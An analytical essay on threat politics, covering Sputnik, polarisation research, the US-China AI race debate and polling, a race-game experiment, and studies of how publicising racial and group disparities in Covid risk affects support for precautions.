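In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) presents the case for this view and its drawbacks. Her first example is from early 1947, when President Truman wanted money to keep communists from taking power in Greece and Turkey, but Americans were tired of foreign commitments. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman presented communism as a global danger, and Congress funded the aid and later the much larger Marshall Plan.

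People who face an outside enemy may remember that they belong to a nation as well as to a party. In social identity theory, the foreign country becomes the out-group and the other party becomes part of "us". Fear can also persuade legislators to give a president powers they would normally keep for themselves. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration spoke of a war on terror in general rather than on al-Qaeda, which helped it win support for invading Iraq and for new powers at home.

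Politicians can also cite the threat from a rival to argue for other causes. In 1952 the Justice Department supported school desegregation, arguing in part that American racism gave communist propagandists material. In 2018 Ted Yoho, a Republican who had first run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, backed a new agency to finance projects in poor countries. He said his change of mind was "all about China".

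Rosenberg adds a motive that does not require national unity. A politician who exaggerates a foreign danger usually suffers little for it, while one who plays it down may be blamed for a disaster. She mentions an exception from 2012, when Barack Obama mocked his opponent Mitt Romney for calling Russia the country's biggest geopolitical threat. But Romney was hurt mainly because he seemed to be underrating terrorism, so this case partly fits the rule.

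### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik 1 weighed 183 pounds, while the first satellite in the American programme was to weigh 3.5 pounds. A second Sputnik, carrying a dog, followed within a month. In December the American rocket rose about three feet and fell apart in flames in front of the press. The United States did not reach orbit until 31 January 1958.

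The government then moved quickly. Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, credits the shock with more money for aerospace and scientific education, and with the creation of NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958. He also says the satellite created the "illusion of a technological gap", so a rival's lead evidently does not have to be real to make a government act.

The effect of the threat is clearest in education. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in three successive Congresses, but each had died in the House. On the day of Sputnik's launch, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent his chairman a memo suggesting that they present the next one as a defence bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. The Senate's oral history page, *Stewart E. McClure*, traces the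 National Defense Education Act to that memo. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* declared that the country's security required the "fullest development" of young people's minds and skills. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*, Eisenhower (1958) called it an "emergency undertaking" that would end after four years.

The Senate had already wanted such a law for years, and Sputnik gave reluctant members of the House a reason to stop resisting it. That reason also affected what the government offered. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*, the act favoured mathematics and science, and students who took its loans had to sign loyalty oaths.

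Accounts disagree about the public mood. Launius calls it hysteria and thinks Eisenhower's administration misjudged it by playing Sputnik down. An informal analysis by the United States Information Agency, made within two weeks of the launch and described in a NASA document collection, also reported near-hysteria. But in a talk recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the social psychologist Donald Michael used opinion polls to argue the opposite. In one poll, 13% of people thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Michael concluded that any trauma was in Washington, where leaders took their cue from the newspapers.

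The polls are better evidence than an informal analysis, though one reporter who talked to people in New Jersey sensed some worry behind their calm. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, a study of press coverage and readers' letters, found no single story of crisis, even in the newspapers. It seems a rival nation can lead a government to act even when its voters are only mildly concerned.

The parties stayed divided after Sputnik. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, opened hearings within two months, and his subcommittee blamed the president and the Republicans for neglecting space. The Democratic governor of Michigan published a poem about a golfing president and a "Commie sky". Republicans had earlier blamed Truman for the communist victory in China, and Launius thinks Johnson saw a chance to attack them in the same way. Eisenhower resisted several plans for a space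 agency before he agreed to one. The pressure on him came partly from opponents who could gain politically by calling him weak.

### Does a threat unite Americans?

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick (2021) tested whether foreign danger reduces partisan polarisation. Earlier writers had mostly compared whole eras, noting that the American parties drew apart after the Soviet Union collapsed. But much else changed in those years, including the South's move to the Republicans, so Myrick looked for more specific evidence.

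She first measured how partisan speeches in Congress about hostile countries were, based on how often software could identify a speaker's party from the speech. Members of Congress used to speak in a less partisan way about countries with which the United States was in a crisis, but that pattern rested on a handful of early crises and has since disappeared.

Myrick then used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between how the president's own party and the other party rated him. The gap narrowed during security crises, but by the next survey, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Elections widened the gap by considerably more than crises narrowed it. Even the unity after September 2001 was brief, and within two years both of her measures of partisanship had reached their highest levels up to that point.

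Her third study was an experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 adults. A fifth of them read nothing, and the rest read a summary of threats from China taken from real intelligence reports. Some read that the warning came from nonpartisan experts, and others that it came from the Trump administration. Among people who read the experts' version, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as among people who read nothing. When the same warning came from the Trump administration, the gap was about twice as large as among people who read nothing, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not. None of the versions made people dislike the other party significantly less.

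The result about Trump may be specific to its time. Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with more than 3,300 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. Support for tougher policies towards China rose by similar amounts in both parties, whoever gave the warning. By then most people in both parties already considered China a threat, so even a warning from the other side's president was easy to believe. People still disliked the opposing party as much as before.

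Myrick's evidence is strong against the claim that a rival unites a divided country, but weaker against the claim that a rival makes governments act, because legislators who loathe each other can still agree on a bill. Rosenberg reports that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose to 84% in 2023, after three decades in which Gallup had never found more than 59%. A politician who wants votes from both parties can use this existing agreement about China.

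### Three claims about the race with China

American politicians have talked of an AI race since about 2017, when China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The phrase covers at least three claims, which imply different policies.

| Claim | Who is in danger, and from what | Policies it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will use AI against us | The nation, from hostile weapons, spying and propaganda | Defence spending, export controls, protection of AI models from theft |
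| The rival will get there first | The nation's wealth and power, if it comes second | Subsidies, faster building permits, lighter rules |
| Both countries face the same danger | Everyone, from accidents, misuse or AI that escapes human control | Agreements and shared safety standards |

A person can believe all three, but they sometimes support different decisions. The Biden and Trump administrations both said they were racing China. If China will use AI against the United States, selling it advanced chips amounts to arming an enemy, and the Biden administration restricted such sales in October 2022. But selling chips helps the United States win if the contest is about whose technology the world uses. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has called the controls "misguided". David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on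 American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

The fear of hostile use can justify some regulation. If a company guards its models badly, a foreign intelligence service may steal them, so an official who worries about China has a reason to require better security. Only the fear of coming second counts directly against safety rules, and only if the rules would slow development considerably.

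Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue for treating the danger as shared. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race could also make war more likely, because governments might hand military decisions to machines and would be unsure who was ahead. And both sides lose if either builds AI far more intelligent than people and loses control of it. They recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem committed to.

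Enemies have made agreements of this kind before. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests. But each country could detect the banned kinds of test from a distance. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, which makes it harder to tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

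### What Americans say about the race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about the AI race in 2018, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results. Everyone in the experiment read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

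Only the Musk article changed opinion significantly. GovAI reports that it led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The appeal to stay ahead had no clear effect, perhaps because all participants had already read about the race in the introduction. Most people weakly agreed both with investing more and with cooperating with China, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT, so it is mainly useful as a sign that people did not see arming and cooperating as opposites.

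Pollsters have since asked how much the race matters. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and the Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked about American leadership by itself. Other pollsters asked people to weigh safeguards against innovation or beating China. Balara (2026) describes a Fox News poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, and Swartz (2026) describes a poll by Change Research in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Jones (2026) covers a poll for a coalition of artists' organisations in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

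| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | A research institute, from its own income and gifts | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more |
| Jones, March 2026 | Human Artistry Campaign, whose members AI threatens | Support for several aims | AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority said yes |
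| Balara, May 2026 | Fox News, with one Democratic and one Republican polling firm | Protect the public interest or promote innovation? | 80% to 19% for protection |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Pew itself | Importance of US leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% less |

RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a race the country must win. Pew's figure looks much lower mostly because the two surveys used different scales, and it rises to 77% if those who called leadership "somewhat" important are included. Neither RAND nor Pew told respondents about any downside of leading, and few people will say they want their country to come second.

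The Fox question has the opposite weakness, since "protecting the public interest" is hard to oppose, and it didn't mention China. The Change Research question is the most direct test, because it named both China and the possible loss of the American lead. More Republicans chose stricter rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than Democrats. Even here, respondents had to accept only a risk of losing the lead, and the question didn't describe what would follow if that happened. An earlier Change Research poll, in March 2025, also found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's progress.

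Many people therefore want both American leadership in AI and safeguards on it. In the Pew survey, 56% of those aged 65 or over thought American leadership was very or extremely important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Support for safeguards in the Fox poll was also highest among older voters, at 88% compared with 66% of younger voters. The polls used different samples, but they suggest that the Americans who care most about the race are often the ones who most want rules.

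Republicans and Democrats differ more on AI leadership than on safety. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. In the Fox poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protection first. The parties disagreed more about international coordination. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

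Fear of being behind does not seem to make Americans want fewer rules. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China had the more advanced AI and 12% thought the United States did. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. That worry probably comes from people's general opinion of China.

### A race in the laboratory

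Being behind may affect competitors more than the public. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which each player chose safe or unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the game had a one in five chance of ending each round, so players didn't know how long the race would last.

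A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. For example, a player who chose unsafe development half the time in the 60% version faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

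They then explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead. This second result is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after their planned tests had failed, and it is not very firm. In their fullest statistical model, the effect of position after two safe choices was only just significant, and it was not significant without an adjustment for each player's opening move.

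The game also leaves out shared disasters, because each player's recklessness endangered only that player's own winnings. Real laboratories and governments employ safety staff and can talk to each other. But if the result applies even partly outside the game, telling officials that they are losing could make them less careful, whether or not it is true. Evidence that a rival is behaving safely might make them more careful.

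### The case against racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says he thinks describing AI development as a race mainly serves as an argument against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should give up safety oversight because speed matters more to its security. He quotes Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

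Abiri does not dispute that AI matters to national security, but he asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. He says that would depend on three assumptions all being true: that the lead a country gains by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies down considerably, and that the benefit of being ahead exceeds the danger of fewer safeguards.

He argues that a lead is unlikely to last, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He responds to concerns about the cost of regulation by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, as environmental standards did for electric cars. He expects deregulation to harm security by making propaganda and hacking easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build later. In the longer term, countries in a hurry might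 deploy AI that they cannot control. If every country deregulates to get ahead, they all give up their safeguards and none gains a lasting advantage.

Abiri's argument about the lead is strong but incomplete. A few months could matter a lot if AI speeds up its own development, because the leader might use them to pull further ahead. Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri, since American rules cannot stop criminals from using a Chinese model. He could answer that followers copy leaders, so safeguards at the frontier delay the danger everywhere. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns pollution. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that regulation costs little than that it speeds up innovation.

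Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of two countries racing for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors and published in Transformer, sets out their joint research. China's main plan for AI aims to spread existing AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a national AGI project would need. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

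Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of an AI race is dangerous because it could come true. When Washington announces a race for dominance, Chinese officials have more reason to start one. In July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published a plan that opened by declaring such a race. One Chinese participant at the conference complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

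The article also examines who benefits. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that his organisation needed billions in public money. One official concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". Companies that urged the Pentagon to buy more AI to counter China, such as Palantir and Scale AI, later won large military contracts. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supported two research centres that helped to shape the Biden administration's strategy against China, so it has funded both sides of this argument.

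### The case for racing

Defenders of the race base their case on the military and political uses of AI, which do not depend on whether China is trying to build AGI. Vance said in Paris that authoritarian governments had already used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance with it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

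They add that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the world will still get the same systems a little later, from developers who answer to a one-party state. David Sacks complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. This is a harsher version of the free-rider argument from climate policy, because a country that cuts emissions alone still gets some benefit from its cuts, while a country that slows its AI alone might lose its ability to defend itself.

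Some defenders also think the lead makes safety possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a country can pause for safety work as it nears the most dangerous systems only if it is well ahead of its rivals. Amodei proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly, deny rivals the best chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the main danger to AI safety would come from another country setting the world's standards.

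China's published plans offer only modest reassurance about this, because a government can change its plans quickly and might not announce its most ambitious military projects. But China also regulates its own AI companies, so an American rule is less likely to leave the United States as the only country with restraints.

The defenders' case is strongest for export controls and military preparation. How well it supports weak safety rules depends on how much stricter rules would slow companies down. Testing a model for a few weeks before release uses up little of a one-year lead, but a larger share of a two-month lead. Amodei himself has favoured both chip controls and mandatory testing. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to slow down at some point, but a leader who believes a rival is close behind may never think it is time to do so.

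### Why leaders talk about a race

The surveys did not ask whether anyone would change their vote over AI, so politicians may not put safety first even if most voters do. A senator who asks constituents whether America should lead in AI will hear that it should, and can honestly quote that answer against a safety bill.

The risk of blame gives politicians a further reason to oppose strict rules. If China later pulls ahead, an opponent can easily blame a legislator who voted for a strict rule. Harm that a stricter rule might have prevented is harder to trace to anybody's vote, especially when spread over many people. In the 2020 campaign, Trump and Joe Biden each accused the other of being weak on China. Leaders who start warning about a rival may also find it hard to stop. Truman warned that aid to the Chinese nationalists would be "pouring money down a rat hole", yet he approved it in 1948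 because his opponents had used his own language about global communism against him.

Invoking a rival nation also helps build coalitions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was exaggerating, since in 2025 Congress declined to suspend the states' AI laws despite warnings about China. But OpenAI evidently saw the advantage, as its proposals for the White House plan that year mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments about copyright and data centres.

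Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants because they hear mostly from organised interests. At the 1958 seminar on Sputnik, the social psychologist Raymond Bauer described the debate over a trade law a few years earlier. Polls showed that most Americans supported the law, but 90% of the letters to Congress on the subject favoured protecting American industry. Support fell below half when pollsters asked about harm to American firms, so politicians could find some support for either position. AI companies can make their case to officials in Washington in person. Several of Trump's main advisers on AI had worked for or invested in technology companies that argued for the race.

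Leaders may still be sincere. Some of the Biden officials who designed the chip controls had worked on AI risks for years, and many believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Their strategy cost American chip companies sales, so it is hard to explain as a favour to the industry as a whole.

The change from Biden to Trump gives some idea of how much the rivalry itself affects policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American investors and officials. David Sacks later cited R1 as proof that the revocation had been right, but Trump had promised it during his campaign, long before R1 was released.

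## Does naming the group at risk change what people support?

Experiments can test one step in the shared-risk view, the claim that people care less about a danger after learning that it falls mainly on another group. Researchers randomly assign people to read a text that names the group at risk or one that does not, then compare what each set of readers supports. This isolates the effect of a single belief, which histories of AIDS policy or of the rivalry with China cannot do because countries and presidents differ in too many ways at once.

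A May 2020 hearing in Wisconsin's Supreme Court on whether the state's stay-at-home order was legal illustrates the claim. The order's defenders cited a 1,200% rise in Covid-19 cases in one county within two weeks. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack objected that the rise came from a meatpacking plant, not from "regular folks". Most of the plant's workers were people of colour. This anecdote cannot show how many people reasoned as she did, or whether hearing about the group at risk changed anyone's mind.

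### AIDS and diabetes

Evan Lieberman had tested his theory this way before the pandemic, in a survey with Dunham and colleagues. In the summer of 2014, they surveyed 1,020 white and 926 Black Americans online and asked each about either AIDS or diabetes. Some participants read a neutral text about the disease. Others read that it was more common in "Black America", or that people's own behaviour could cause it (unprotected sex with several partners for HIV, poor diet and lack of exercise for diabetes), or both.

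The results did not support the main prediction, which the researchers registered before analysing the data. They expected Black participants who read about both race and behaviour to deny the danger to protect their group's reputation. Instead, these participants' estimates of the risk were, if anything, higher than those of Black participants who read only about behaviour. Few of the other effects were statistically significant, and with so many comparisons, chance could have produced most of those that were.

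One result did suggest that group figures can make beliefs diverge by race. White participants who read only about race became more confident in official statistics on racial gaps in disease, by about 8 points compared with white participants who read the neutral text. This happened for both AIDS and diabetes. Black participants' confidence tended to fall, but not by enough to rule out chance. People may trust figures more readily when they make their own group look good. But white participants' trust did not rise after the text that mentioned both race and behaviour, as the researchers had expected it to.

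The experiment was a weak test of the theory, partly because participants had probably heard the information before and one more sentence about race was unlikely to change much. Before they read anything, Black participants' average concern about AIDS was already 63 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for white participants. Most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education and knowing someone with the disease. The diabetes text also had an unintended effect. White participants who read that a poor diet and too little exercise cause diabetes thought that they or people they knew were more likely to get it, perhaps because they recognised their own habits.

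### Lieberman's forecast for Covid-19

In April 2020, American news organisations began to report that Covid-19 was killing Black people at much higher rates than white people. In the SSRC essay, Lieberman warned that white Americans might decide the virus was "not our problem", demand fewer precautions and follow them less carefully. He thought Black Americans might resent being blamed for the epidemic. He contrasted the United States with Canada, where health authorities had chosen not to collect or report Covid figures by race. He feared a backlash but did not firmly predict one, and he added that it might depend on how much the groups already trusted each other.

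Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, found some evidence of the backlash. In the last days before the 2020 presidential election, they recruited 1,505 white American adults through a website for paid online tasks. A third read an article about Covid infections in the general population. Another third read that infections and deaths were disproportionately high among racial minorities. The final third also read this, with an explanation that long-standing inequality had left minorities with worse health care and more chronic illness.

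| Average score | General article | Racial gap | Racial gap explained by inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for precautions (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Fear of Covid-19 (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| Empathy for the most vulnerable (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.77 |

Both articles about race reduced support for precautions such as masks and limits on crowds. The larger drop, 0.24 points, is 6% of the scale's range, and the people who read that article still strongly supported precautions on average. The paper's figures show a significant fall in fear of the virus only when the article also explained the racial gap, although Medical Xpress (2022) reported that reading about the gap made people less afraid. The simpler article therefore reduced support for precautions without significantly reducing fear, which is hard to explain if people support precautions less because they feel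 safer.

Skinner-Dorkenoo and her co-authors had hoped that explaining the gap would prevent a backlash, but the explanation seems to have made it worse. They suggest that white readers took it to mean that the gap would last and that they would not soon become the worse-off group. In Lieberman's theory, majorities make the same mistake during an epidemic.

The team had also run a survey of 498 white Americans that September. Those who thought the racial gap was larger were less afraid of Covid, but this link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much people attributed the gap to inequality. Seeing a larger gap did not directly predict support for precautions. The experiment is much better evidence than this correlation.

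### An average that hides two opposite reactions

White Americans differ in how they feel about Black Americans, so a single average can be misleading. Stephens-Dougan (2022), in *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 591 white adults in late May 2020. She first asked how hardworking and intelligent they thought Black and white people were. She classed the 26% who rated Black people lower on either quality as prejudiced. All participants then read the numbers of Covid cases and deaths in several states, and about half also read about the racial gap in deaths.

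The table shows the estimated share of each group that agreed with each statement. The other participants' figures for visiting parks come from the coefficients of her statistical model.

| Opinion | Prejudiced, not told of the gap | Prejudiced, told | Others, not told | Others, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a mask is not important | 46% | 75% | 41% | 37% |
| Stay-at-home orders threaten my rights | 27% | 55% | 31% | 21% |
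| People should be able to visit parks without restrictions | 11% | 29% | 24% | 21% |
| Black people follow distancing rules half the time or less | 77% | 90% | 67% | 57% |

Prejudiced participants became much more hostile to precautions when they read about the racial gap, while the others moved slightly the other way. Stephens-Dougan found no average effect across the whole sample, and the question about stay-at-home orders shows how the two shifts can cancel out. The share who saw the orders as a threat to their rights rose by 28 percentage points among the 26% of participants who were prejudiced, which adds about 7 points to the overall share, and fell by 10 points among the other 74%, which takes about 7 away. The overall share was therefore about 30% whether or not people had read about the gap. An official who looked only at the average would miss that the information had divided the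 public.

An average can also mislead in the other direction. A newspaper might report that telling white Americans about the gap makes them oppose masks, when most of them hardly changed their minds. The average matters most if a government needs majority support for a mask rule, but if it needs nearly everybody to wear a mask, a hostile quarter of the population is a serious problem even when the average does not change.

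Subgroup effects are less certain than averages because they rest on fewer people. Only about 150 participants in this experiment counted as prejudiced, or roughly 75 for each version of the text, so a difference of 28 points represents about 20 people. Oddly, the prejudiced participants who did not read about the gap were less likely than the others to want unrestricted parks or to see a threat to their rights. If chance made that small group unusually cautious, the information would seem more harmful than it was. Stephens-Dougan also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. But she registered her hypotheses in advance, and on all four questions the two groups' reactions differed by more than chance would readily explain.

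A Covid experiment that Lieberman ran with Allison Harell in August and September 2020 found the same kind of division in a much larger sample. In it, 3,961 American adults rated their feelings towards racial groups on a scale from cold to warm, and some then learned that Black Americans had died of Covid at 2.5 times the rate of white Americans (Dizikes, *Study reveals mixed reactions about Covid-19 health disparities*). *How information about race-based health disparities affects policy preferences* (Harell and Lieberman, 2021) reports that white participants with favourable views of Black people became more supportive of a concerted public health response. Those with colder views saw less risk and wanted a less aggressive response. About 15% of white participants had an unfavourable view.

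In this experiment, the white participants with colder feelings were already less supportive of strong Covid policies, and the information widened the gap. That makes the reversed pattern among the uninformed participants in the smaller experiment look even more like chance. Stephens-Dougan criticised Harell and Lieberman's measure of prejudice because it did not compare each person's feelings about Black people with their feelings about white people. Someone who gives everybody a low score may be negative about people in general rather than racist. Still, the two measures produced the same division, which gives some confidence that it is real.

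Lieberman's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about most white Americans but broadly right about a minority. In Public Health Post's *Communicating Covid-19 Racial Disparities*, he and Harell write that this minority concluded that "this is their problem, not ours", even though many of them stood to benefit from the same policies.

### Null results and other kinds of group

Other experiments found no backlash. In *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, Fox, Choi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,353 adults in New York State just before the first vaccine became available. About half read an article saying that racism had caused unequal harm from Covid and that vaccination campaigns should focus on disadvantaged minorities. The others read that health workers and other essential workers should come first. In the first group, 41% said they would definitely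 get the vaccine, compared with 43% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant effect among white, Black or Hispanic participants, or among supporters of either presidential candidate.

The sample was large enough to rule out a big average effect, but not a modest effect in one subgroup. Only 194 participants had voted for Donald Trump, and the survey did not measure racial prejudice, so it could have missed a division like the one Stephens-Dougan found. The two studies also measured different outcomes. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, whereas people under a stay-at-home order give something up partly for others, and they may be more willing to refuse a sacrifice than a benefit.

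A later pair of experiments contradicts the finding that explaining the racial gap makes white people care less. According to JBHE's *Black Americans Are More Concerned and More Willing to Take Action*, a team led by Cornell University researchers surveyed about 9,500 American adults between August 2023 and January 2024. Some read about the gap alone, and others also read about the long-standing discrimination behind it. White participants showed no sign of a backlash against the added explanation. The sample was six times as large as Skinner-Dorkenoo's, so this result deserves more weight on that point. But everyone read about the gap, so the experiments could not show whether mentioning it at all reduces support. Most governments had also dropped their Covid restrictions by the time of the surveys, and opposing restrictions meant much less than in 2020.

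Naming a group at risk may cause a backlash even when the group isn't defined by race. For *Disparate impact pandemic framing decreases public concern for health consequences*, Yildirim (2020) showed 2,617 American adults one of three short videos. One presented Covid as a danger to everybody, another stressed the danger to old and sick people, and the third stressed the danger to the poor. People who saw the video about the old and sick rated the threat from Covid 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale than those who saw the video about everybody. They also gave saving the economy 0.20 points more weight relative to saving lives. The video about the poor had weaker effects, which disappeared once Yildirim adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

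Few Americans think of the old as an out-group in the way that some think of another race, and many have elderly parents. The simplest explanation is that healthy people heard that they were fairly safe and believed it. Perceived threat fell by 0.18 points among people with no one at risk in their family and by 0.06 among the rest, as self-interest would predict. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that having a relative at risk mattered. The study also had no neutral video. The message that everyone was in danger may have raised concern, so the message about the old and sick may not have lowered it.

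All these experiments took place in the United States, so they cannot test whether group figures do less harm where racial boundaries are weaker, as Lieberman's theory predicts. A survey also cannot show that a government would respond to the change in opinion. The experiments support a modest version of the individual-level step, in which group figures make the minority of people who are prejudiced care less and have little or no effect on everyone else.

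### The case for publishing group figures

Naming a group may sometimes reduce support for protecting it, but Skinner-Dorkenoo told Medical Xpress that ignoring disparities could not be the answer. Harell and Lieberman's results give one reason to disclose them. Black participants who had not known about the racial gap thought their own risk was higher after learning of it. Warning people in danger is a main purpose of public health information, and a government that hides the gap to avoid offending prejudiced people fails to warn those who most need it.

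Withholding the figures would not stop people from thinking about disease in racial terms either. Lieberman recalls in the SSRC essay that, before American states published figures, rumours spread that Black people were being spared. By the autumn of 2020 the gap was common knowledge. In Skinner-Dorkenoo's experiment, even the white participants who read the general article thought Covid was hitting people of colour harder, averaging 5.6 on a scale where 4 meant no difference. Reading about the gap raised the average only to about 6. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more reminder after months of news, and we can learn little from them about what would have happened if nobody had published the figures.

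Officials also need figures for each group to decide where to put clinics and tests, and campaigners need them to show that a government has neglected a group. Neither use requires every public announcement to focus mainly on group differences. Lieberman suggested telling Black Americans about their own risk and reminding others that everyone loses while a pandemic lasts. Yildirim recommended stressing solidarity even when reporting that a disease affects some groups more.

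Combining the two messages may be hard. Wicke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing message strategies that minimize White Americans' backlash to racial equity information*, gave 871 white Americans one of two messages in favour of a redistributive policy. Both said that the policy would benefit everyone, but one added that it would especially benefit racial minorities. People who read the addition were angrier, endorsed more harmful stereotypes and assigned less responsibility to the government. The experiment tested messages about who benefits from a policy rather than who is at risk, and people's resentment of help for another group may be stronger than their indifference to its illness. Still, the results suggest that opening with a statement about everyone does not prevent a backlash against the rest of the message.

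### The AI harm that everyone shares

A trial published by the research organisation Social Change Lab in March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act on them. Environmental damage had the highest index score, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Extinction is the most widely shared danger that anyone attributes to AI, since it would spare no group, so its low score suggests that sharing a danger is not enough to make people act. The trial also measured some real behaviour, and more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation.

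The index ranks harms by how far they moved people to act, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that only 14% of people cared about it. It also does not measure how likely or serious people thought each harm was. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still see no point in writing to a member of parliament about it. Opinion in other countries might differ from opinion in Britain.

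The harm that ranked first in the trial is also widely shared, since a data centre that uses a town's water or raises its electricity bills affects nearly everyone who lives there. The trial therefore does not show that people prefer to act on dangers to particular groups. Extinction differs in that it has not happened, it has no victims yet, and it is hard to see what a citizen could do to prevent it. This suggests that people are more likely to act on a danger if it is vivid, and that a shared danger is not necessarily vivid. The trial does not contradict the claim that people discount a danger when they associate it with an out-group, since nobody thinks of extinction as an out-group's problem. It does count against a simpler version of the theory, in which persuading people that they are all at risk would be enough.

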